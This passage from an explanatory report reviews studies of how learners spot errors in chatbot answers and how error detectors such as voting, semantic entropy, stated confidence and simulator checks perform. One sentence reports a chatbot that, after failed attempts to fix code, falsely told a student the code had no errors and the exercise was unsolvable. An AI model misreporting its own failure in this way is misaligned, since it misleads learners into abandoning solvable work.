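Neither result shows how often students in general notice wrong answers. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an unfamiliar topic is closer to the statistics learners, while one who reviews a solution to last year's coursework is closer to the engineering students.

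### Finding an error and correcting it

Even students who know that a solution contains errors may not find them. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes an exam task in a Georgia Tech power engineering course usually taken by final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. The students had to find, explain and correct the errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1.

In the problem, a 100-volt source supplies a load that uses 50 watts of real power. The load also exchanges reactive power with the source, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. This varies between −36 and 60 volt-amperes reactive (VAr). An inductor and a capacitor can cancel some of it. The inductor stays connected, but a switch can connect or disconnect the capacitor. The task is to choose both components, and when to use the switch, so that the lowest power factor is as close to 1 as possible.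 With real power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ at the source, the power factor is

$$\frac{P}{\sqrt{P^2 + Q^2}}$$

The o1 solution cancels the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range, which leaves 48 VAr in the middle, where the power factor falls to 0.72. The best design cancels it a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, at −12 and 36 VAr. The source then handles at most 24 VAr, and the power factor never falls below 0.90.

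Most of o1's arithmetic was right, but the solution contained two other errors. It gave the maximum that could remain as 60 or 96 VAr, although it had correctly given 48 VAr a few lines earlier, and it wrongly ruled out any better design.

Of the 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Eight gave a fully correct solution, and another seven corrected the component values and the power factors. The students who found no errors only partly overlapped with those who did worst at correcting them, so finding errors and correcting them were partly separate skills.

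Students had found errors more easily in Fall 2023, when the course used a similar problem and a GPT-4 solution with nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious. In one, GPT-4 gave a capacitor's reactance as 4,167 ohms, a thousand times what its own formula produced. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all the errors, but only 10 gave a fully correct solution. The problems and marking differed between the two years, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model's remaining errors can become harder to spot as the model improves.

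In 2025, one student solved the problem before reading o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then did not know how to proceed. Talkington and Molzahn suggest that newer models often make errors like those of students. They wrote the problems themselves, so the models could not simply have been repeating students' mistakes on those problems from their training data. If the errors are alike, a lecturer cannot easily tell a copied solution from an honest misunderstanding.

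The evidence for this resemblance is largely one student's remark and the teachers' impressions, which is weak support. However, cancelling the reactive power at both ends of the range is a tempting shortcut that a student and a model could easily both take. Solving a problem independently and comparing answers is normally a good check, but it fails when both solutions contain the same mistake. OpenAI's o3, released at the end of that semester, solved both power factor problems essentially correctly, though it still had trouble with equations for the flow of power through a network.

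Learners can also misapply or reject a correct answer. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a chatbot gave a student the correct formula for a change in entropy, heat divided by temperature. The student divided 100 by 20, apparently using the temperature in degrees Celsius. Another student who received the same formula correctly divided by 293 kelvin. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who received a correct program, made a mistake when copying it, and then dismissed the program.

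Another student in that study asked a chatbot to fix faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot wrongly answered that the code had no errors and that the exercise therefore had no solution. A learner who believes such an answer may give up on a solvable problem.

### Learning from a tutor that makes mistakes

A tutor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 165 undergraduates in an introductory physics course. The students took a 30-question test on forces and motion, spent up to 40 minutes with an AI based on GPT-4o, and then took the Force Concept Inventory, which covers the same ideas.

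The treatment group talked with the AI about the questions they had got wrong. The researchers had told them to see the AI as a fallible peer that could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. The control group also learned which questions they had got wrong, but talked with the AI about historical figures in physics. The researchers excluded students who failed an attention check or rushed the second test, which left 141 students.

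| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes (70 students) | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history (71 students) | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The treatment group scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the second test. This is good evidence that talking through mistakes with the AI helped, at least in the short term, since the students took the second test straight afterwards. It does not show that the warning helped, because no group discussed its mistakes without the warning.

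The 40% error rate also exaggerates how unreliable the AI was in these conversations, because it came from a test in which GPT-4o answered the questions by itself. In the conversations, the researchers gave it the correct answer. Six physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations and found a definitely incorrect statement in nearly 20% and a wrong explanation of the key idea in 11%. The learners rated 91% of the conversations as fairly or very helpful, but the graders found a clear explanation of the key idea in only about 55%.

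Students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the AI had explained the idea clearly, poorly or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues conclude that thinking about and discussing a concept may matter more than the accuracy of the explanation. That conclusion is tentative because students were not randomly assigned to good or bad explanations, and only about 90 conversations explained the key idea wrongly, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI also had the right answer even when its explanation was bad. In 6% of conversations, the graders judged that the student had accepted the AI's explanation and seemed to learn the idea incorrectly.

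In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, an experiment on mathematics feedback, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups received feedback from a language model on 12 problems, with errors in none, half or all of it, depending on the group. The fourth group received no feedback. The learners answered the same questions before and after.

Learners whose feedback was always correct and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than learners who received no feedback. The researchers found no such advantage for learners with errors in half of their feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent more time on the task than those without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who already knew more mathematics were better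 at recognizing the errors.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners whose feedback was constantly wrong noticed the errors, which made them think harder. That could also explain why feedback that was wrong half the time did not help as much, since it is harder to recognize as unreliable. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the weaker result could also be due to chance. Because the questions before and after were identical, some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

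These results are compatible with the losses in the statistics experiment. Feedback that is always wrong is easy to distrust, whereas the statistics learners mostly failed to report the errors. A student using a late-2026 model on standard homework is more like the statistics learners, because nearly every answer is right and the student has little reason to become suspicious.

### Warnings, uncertain wording and shorter answers

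Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a similar warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some students read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully.

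Students who were warned about Maddox asked it for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but their error rate and the time they spent on each step did not change significantly. Asking for more hints does not mean that they checked them. The hints were all correct because the researchers had written them in advance, so the experiment could not test whether a warning helps students catch errors.

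Warnings had no clear effect in a larger study of a nontechnical writing task. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people wrote about their political opinions and could edit an AI version of their text. Without a warning, they edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs. Pop-up notices that they had to acknowledge did not reliably change that rate, even when the notices named a specific distortion, such as making opinions seem more extreme.

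*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people who already used AI regularly disliked vague, repeated warnings and preferred specific advice, such as being told to verify results before using them. This preference does not show which wording makes people check.

Changing the answers themselves may be more effective than adding a notice. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics experiment, tested a chatbot that gave shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. The shorter replies probably helped because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it, but an incorrect fact may look just as plausible in a short reply.

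Learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. If a chatbot sounds equally unsure about every reply, its tone cannot help learners tell wrong replies from right ones. Some may then stop using it and miss its correct answers too. Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible. To be credible, the chatbot would have to sound less sure when it was more likely to be wrong.

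### What students say about checking

Students report checking AI answers far more often than experiments suggest they do. Niksiar, Michalaka and Giogli (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Enhanced Engineering Education*, surveyed 72 civil and mechanical engineering students, and 72% said they double-checked AI answers. The most common methods were comparing them with trusted online sources (45%) and with class notes or textbooks (30%). Another 18% said they did not check, in some cases because they used AI only for tasks such as correcting grammar.

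The statistics learners had a textbook, a search engine and a reason to look for mistakes, yet they reported only about 15% of the errors. The surveyed students were different people studying a different subject, but exaggeration probably does not fully explain the gap between what they said and this result. A student who checks one answer in five can truthfully say in a survey that they double-check, and students who check only the answers that look odd will miss plausible errors.

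*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) cites a study in which physics students used ChatGPT as a laboratory partner. Groups that knew more physics, or better understood how language models work, tended to judge its answers better, while weaker groups were more likely to accept them as true.

Students also use AI to check their own work. In local surveys for *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026), 71% of undergraduates in introductory physics said they did so at least sometimes before submitting homework. The best current models can help with this because they usually find a mistake planted in a neatly typed truss solution. But the check fails if the student and the model make the same error, as happened with the power factor problem.

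### Exercises in finding model errors

Some lecturers now have students criticize AI solutions in class. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing students for this. In an introductory physics course, 15 groups of three solved a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. Another nine groups criticized an AI solution to the same problem, guided by 15 questions about its diagrams, physics, mathematics and logic. Each preparation took about half an hour.

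All 24 groups then judged a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem, about a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl. The model had skipped the numerical calculation needed to plot the sphere's height and given only a rough description.

Many groups that had prepared by solving a problem gave the AI solution high marks because it looked polished and well organized. Several others criticized it on the basis of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised criticism noticed the missing calculation and undefined symbols more often, as experts had. Borse and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. It involved few groups, and the researchers judged the guided groups on almost exactly the task they had practised.

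A larger experiment tested whether such exercises help students learn the subject. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, studied 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six homework assignments ended with a difficult exercise. Half the class solved it, while the other half asked ChatGPT-4o for a solution and graded it, explaining any serious errors. The researchers assigned students at random by study group, and the halves swapped tasks after the midterm.

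In one exercise, students had to find the longest amusement park ride they could build from a set of spare parts. ChatGPT failed to sort the parts first and often used a one-dimensional table where the problem needed a two-dimensional one. A midterm question required similar reasoning.

| Average score | Graded ChatGPT's solutions | Solved the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exercises, homework 1–3 (out of 10) | 5.97 | 5.85 |
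| Related midterm question (out of 15) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Whole midterm (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Difficult exercises, homework 4–6 (out of 10) | 6.72 | 4.15 |
| Related final exam question (out of 15) | 5.43 | 5.79 |
| Whole final exam (out of 113) | 59.1 | 58.2 |

Students scored higher on homework when they graded ChatGPT's solutions, but no difference in exam scores was statistically significant. The two homework tasks had different marking schemes, so the higher homework scores may mean only that finding a flaw is easier than devising an algorithm and proving that it works.

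The midterm gives the cleaner comparison, because by the final exam both halves of the class had done both kinds of exercise. Its results make a large benefit or loss unlikely. But the difficult exercises were worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment, so even useful ones might have had little effect on a whole exam. The median score on the related midterm question was zero in both groups, so more than half the students seem to have scored zero, and the question could hardly have shown a difference.

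The exams tested whether students could design algorithms, not whether they could find errors in a model's work, so the exercises may have improved a skill that Dickey and colleagues did not measure. The researchers had also chosen problems that ChatGPT consistently failed to solve, so students could learn to expect a flaw every time. When using a chatbot for their own homework, they would first have to work out whether the answer contained an error.

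## Detecting errors from the model's own answers

A student without an answer key can ask the model the same question again or ask how confident it is. Researchers have turned both ideas into automatic checks. Some count or compare repeated answers, and others take a confidence score from the model's text, token probabilities or internal activity. These checks need no outside source, so they also work on questions nobody has answered before.

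### Voting over repeated answers

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model solves the same problem several times at a temperature above zero, and the software keeps the most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 runs raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on a set of school-level word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) lists a smaller gain of 6.4 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The gain may be smaller partly because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes are not divided among several answers.

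Suppose only two answers compete, and the right one has a chance $p$ on each run. With five runs, it wins if it comes up at least three times:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If the wrong answers are all the same, a majority vote over five answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 68.3% and lowers a 40% chance to 31.7%. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. If the wrong answers are all different, two right answers out of five are enough to win, so voting raises a 40% chance of being right to 66.3%.

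This arithmetic applies to one question at a time, and voting changes nothing for a model that gets the same questions right on every run. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, expresses the problem as a number of effective votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight runs are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each run a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem.

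Voting can make a right answer less likely on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small open models answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics 64 times each. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised the chance of a right answer on some questions by far more than it lowered it on most of the others.

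High agreement also did not mean the vote could be trusted. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, barely better than guessing among four options. Stronger models would do much better on these questions but would still find other questions hard.

Voting corrects few errors when a model is already accurate. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo considers this too small a gain for about 15 times as many tokens. But the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, although the difference comes from only a handful of problems. A reduction of that size could justify the extra tokens for a calculation that someone will build from, even if not for routine homework.

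The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got slightly worse with more than 15 samples. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and this second model may have caused the decline.

### Comparing what the answers mean

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. For longer text, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It generates several versions of a passage with the same model and checks each sentence of one version against the others. In one variant, a language model is used to label each of the other versions 0 if it supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence with an invented detail that appears in no other version scores close to 1.

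*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on biographies and on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. About 86% of those solutions contained errors. The table shows how well two variants of SelfCheckGPT picked out the correct text, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Random guessing scores about the same as the percentage of the text that is correct.

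| | Biographies | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.0 | 13.7 |
| Comparing word frequencies | 58.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3.5 comparing the versions | 67.1 | 57.0 |

Word frequencies were almost useless in mathematics, presumably because right and wrong solutions to a problem use much the same words. GPT-3.5 did far better than guessing, but a similar method that used GPT-4o to make the comparisons scored only 24.3 in mathematics. The variant with GPT-3.5 scored 95.7 at picking out incorrect solutions, but guessing would score about 86 because so many of the solutions were wrong.

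Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which GPT-3.5 judged. The simplest version needs only the size of each group:

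$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{n}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of answers in group $c$ and $n$ is the total. Take the compressor that needs 250 kJ/kg, or 160 kJ/kg if a model wrongly multiplies by the efficiency. If six answers give 250, three give 160 and one gives 200, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy of 2.303 nats. The user has to choose the entropy above which an answer counts as unreliable.

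The entropy is zero whether all ten answers are 160 or all ten are 250, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. It also doesn't depend on which answer is in the majority. With six answers of 160, three of 250 and one other, the entropy would still be 0.898, but voting would pick the wrong number, 160.

Researchers usually score such detectors by the chance that they rate a random right answer as more reliable than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including a set of school mathematics problems. Entropy based on the exact wording averaged 0.691, because it also counts harmless rephrasing as uncertainty. The tests used early models, such as Llama 2. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that change arbitrarily between runs,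 and they state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

The software can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. In engineering, it would need a tolerance to treat 250 and 249.8 kJ/kg as the same answer. Muhammed and colleagues point out that two mathematical solutions can share most of their working but end in different numbers. Comparing only the final numbers avoids that problem, but it can miss a faulty step that happens to lead to the right number.

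### Reading the model's confidence

Asking a model for a percentage costs almost nothing. The percentage is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right on about 90% of the questions where it states 90%. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and scored them with

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

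where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds only 0.01. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics, but Flash-Lite did poorly even there. One mathematics problem was to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result, which gives 85. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the best models' lead comes from answering more questions correctly.

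Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer, so users cannot use it to identify the wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence averaged about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

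Token probabilities are an alternative when the service provides them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that they separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated percentages. But they are better at revealing missing knowledge than at revealing faulty reasoning. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that the spread of token probabilities predicted errors much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning than on questions that needed more.

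Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. The average over a solution of about 600 tokens mostly measured how fluent the text was. At the answer letter, the model nearly always gave one option almost all the probability. Even when a run disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next. The working had already determined the answer, so a high probability showed only that the letter matched the working.

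A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Terven and colleagues used it to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show, after adjusting the scores on 500 questions with known answers. They then trained a separate version of the model to judge answers. On trivia questions, using the trained judge raised the share of answers shown from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, the trained judge still did worse under the study's scoring rule than a system that never answered.

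Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from this activity whether an answer is right. A probe adds little computation to each answer, but it must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a simple probe averaged 0.687 and did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

The length of a model's answer can help predict whether it is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models and found that length alone separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where harder problems tend to get longer answers. On multiple-choice questions, the scores were only 0.521 to 0.798. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" also seemed to work for one model, but only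 because longer answers contain more of them.

### Stable errors and consistency

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder stable errors are to detect than unstable ones. They counted an error as stable if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the greedy one. They tested how well each method separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

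| Method | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Internal probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On stable errors, semantic entropy fell from second best to slightly worse than guessing. It scored below 0.5 because the model repeats these errors every time, while some of its right answers vary. The probe kept much of its accuracy, so a model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that its answers do not show. However, the probe had been trained on similar questions, and its score on stable errors fell to 0.73 when it was trained on trivia instead.

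In the Qwen and Llama families, unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, but stable errors, like those GPT-5.1 made on some physics questions, did not. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of larger models' errors.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, so the model was otherwise the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems that most runs got wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

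Agreement between runs still detected errors well on these mathematics problems. For the same model, agreement separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.939 with reasoning on and 0.956 with it off. On four other sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the scores fell to 0.830 and 0.893. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes with higher confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set was significantly better than counting votes equally.

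In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked whether common detectors track correctness. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered. An answer counted as consistent if it stayed mostly the same across the versions, which is a different test from repeating identical text. On a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy hardly changed between versions, but its answers to about 60% of the questions did.

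They then took the scores from four detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, and compared each model's average for right and wrong answers, and for consistent and inconsistent answers. Across three benchmarks, the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests, compared with 6 of 12 for right and wrong answers. None of the detectors significantly separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where most errors were consistent.

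Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. But six of the 12 results were significant, which suggests a milder conclusion, that detectors can detect errors when wrong answers are also inconsistent. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the scores for each model hides how well a detector does on individual answers. The study tested no model newer than Llama 3 and left out more advanced detectors.

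### Procedures for repeatable engineering output

Engineers may want repeatable output even when they cannot prove it is right. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (*Toward Epistemic Stability*, 2026) tested five procedures at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company. They ran each procedure 100 times on one task with a version of GPT-5. The same model then judged whether the result was better than its answer to a plain prompt.

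| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again until two replies in a row are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write from them | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Split the work into four single tasks | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add each component's role, normal range and fault limits to the sensor data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |

The first procedure uses agreement between answers as a sign of quality, but Freeman and colleagues warn that stable answers can still be wrong. Two project plans sometimes passed the similarity check even though one contained a task that the other lacked. Two similar answers can also leave out the same thing.

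Extracting the facts first did badly because the model then wrote its plan without the original request and dropped requirements such as monitoring and security. In a trial of ten runs, giving the model the request again raised the share of "better" verdicts to 80%.

The perfect result for the sensor data is plausible, since a valve reading of 100 means little without the normal range. But all 100 runs concerned the same air-conditioning fault, and there was no answer key to check the diagnoses against. The judge may also have favoured longer replies. A person who reviewed 20 of the results agreed that the preferred replies were more useful, but found the model too lenient about wordiness. The test shows that the added data reliably improved one diagnosis in the model's own judgment, but it did not measure how often the diagnosis was right.

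### Cost, access and the errors each method catches

| Method | Extra work for each question | Access needed | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Several more runs, often 5 to 40 in total | Answers only | Wrong answers that lose the vote |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several more runs and a check of each sentence against each version | Text only | Statements that change between runs |
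| Semantic entropy | About ten runs and comparisons of meaning | Text only in the simplest version | Answers whose meaning changes between runs |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | Text only | Errors the model gives a low percentage |
| Token probabilities | None, or one short extra request for P(True) | Token probabilities | Mainly gaps in knowledge |
| Internal probe | Very little, after training on answers of known correctness | The model's internal activity | Some stable errors, if the questions resemble the training examples |

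A student using an ordinary chatbot can ask the question again or ask for its confidence as a percentage, but cannot read token probabilities or internal activity. For a numerical problem, the most practical of these checks is comparing the final answers from three to five new chats, though this exposes only errors that change from one chat to the next. The probe is the best of these methods for errors that repeat, but the hardest to use, because companies do not release the internal activity of their commercial models.

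### How often a warning is right

Detectors have the same problem as the students who rejected correct solutions: the rarer errors become, the more of the warnings are false. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct. The same detector gives very different results at other error rates:

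| Share of answers that are wrong | Warnings that are correct | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The same detector that seemed impressive on a 2023 model can therefore be a nuisance on a 2026 model. It may still be worth using. At a 5% error rate, an engineer who rechecks the 135 answers flagged out of 1,000 finds 40 of the 50 errors without reading the other 865. But a student may start ignoring the warnings if most of them turn out to be false.

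The 80% catch rate is also optimistic if many of the remaining errors are stable. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong answers are stable, and the detector flags them no more often than right answers. It then catches 16 of the 20 unstable errors but only 3 of the 30 stable ones, so 27 of the 31 errors it misses are stable. About 17% of its warnings are correct.

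## Checking answers against calculation, sources and other models

Voting and semantic entropy miss an error that a model repeats on every run. Catching such an error requires checking the model's answers against something else, such as a physical law, a separate calculation, a reference book or another model.

### The compressor, checked by hand

In the compressor example, the ideal work is 200 kJ/kg. Dividing by the 80% efficiency gives the correct answer of 250 kJ/kg, but a model that multiplies instead gets 160 kJ/kg. Only some simple checks expose this mistake.

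| Check | Applied to the answer of 160 kJ/kg | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Units | kJ/kg is right for work per kilogram | Passes |
| Order of magnitude | 160 is close to 200 | Passes |
| Special case: 100% efficiency | Multiplying and dividing both give 200 | Passes |
| Limiting case: efficiency near zero | Multiplying gives almost no work, when the work should grow without limit | Fails |
| Physical bound | The actual work is less than the ideal 200 | Fails |
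| Recomputation | 200 / 0.80 = 250 | Fails |

The unit check passes because efficiency is a ratio without units. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that matching units are necessary but not sufficient for a correct formula, since a stray factor such as 4π also has no units.

They also stress that a test case is useful only if the answer is known without the formula. The acceleration of a block sliding down a slope at angle α, with a friction coefficient μ, is

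$$a = g(\sin\alpha - \mu\cos\alpha)$$

The formula correctly gives $g$ at 90°, where the block is in free fall, but nobody could judge its result at 27° without measuring.

The bound check is quick but catches errors in only one direction. An answer of 220 kJ/kg would pass despite also being wrong. The check also depends on the ideal value being right. In Düzkar's full-cycle problems, errors in a machine's ideal exit state were strongly correlated with errors in its actual one (0.94). Subtracting the reported enthalpies can expose other errors, because models occasionally gave a turbine work that did not match them.

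Software can apply bounds automatically. The grading instructions in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) call for a penalty if a solution has a negative density or a heat engine more efficient than the Carnot limit, the theoretical maximum. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), a system that writes physics problems, discards any with a negative mass or a friction coefficient outside the range 0 to 1. The friction coefficient of soft rubber on dry asphalt can exceed 1, so this bound can reject a valid problem.

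Checking an answer against some bounds requires knowledge of the field. In an example from *PhysDox* (2026), a model recommends measuring a muscle signal 500 times a second to save power. The signal contains frequencies up to 500 Hz, so it must be measured more than 1,000 times a second.

These checks remain useful even for the strongest models. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, such as radiation doses and the thickness of shielding walls. The four best scored at least 99.3%, and only five of their answers contained real errors. Three of those were misplaced decimal points that made a dose wrong by a factor of ten, which anyone who knew roughly what dose to expect would notice.

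### Recomputing the answer

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, had a program check a model's algebra while the model was still generating its solution. The program picks out each completed equation, substitutes numbers and compares the two sides. If they differ, it deletes any text after the faulty line, adds a note with the two values and lets the model continue.

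Three open models attempted 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics five times each. With the checker, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. The models used only 6% to 7% more tokens. About 82% of the best model's gain came from problems it solved in only some runs without the checker, so the method did little for stable errors. It would not correct the compressor answer either, because the program tests each equation by itself without comparing it with the problem, and 200 × 0.80 is 160.

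Düzkar's trial with CoolProp showed that a property library has a similar limit, since it supplies the right values but cannot correct a poor choice of formula. On two types of gas-turbine cycle, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept using a formula for constant specific heat although the problem specified variable specific heat, and it scored only 69.7% and 48.4%.

There is stronger evidence for checking answers with circuit simulators. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83 problems from an undergraduate course at Georgia Tech. Gemini described each circuit in words and solved the problem from that description. It then converted the description into an input file for ngspice, an open-source simulator, and software compared Gemini's answer with the simulator's.

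| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 66 (79.5%) |
| With image tools to help read the diagrams | 71 (85.5%) |
| With the simulator check and a second attempt | 76 (91.6%) |
| With human corrections | 81 (97.6%) |

Twelve answers were still wrong after the image tools were used. The simulator's results differed from 11 of these, and also from two correct answers. Running Gemini again fixed five of the 11, so the simulator was mainly useful for identifying which answers to retry. Accuracy reached 91.6% with the automatic checks alone and a final 97.6% with human help.

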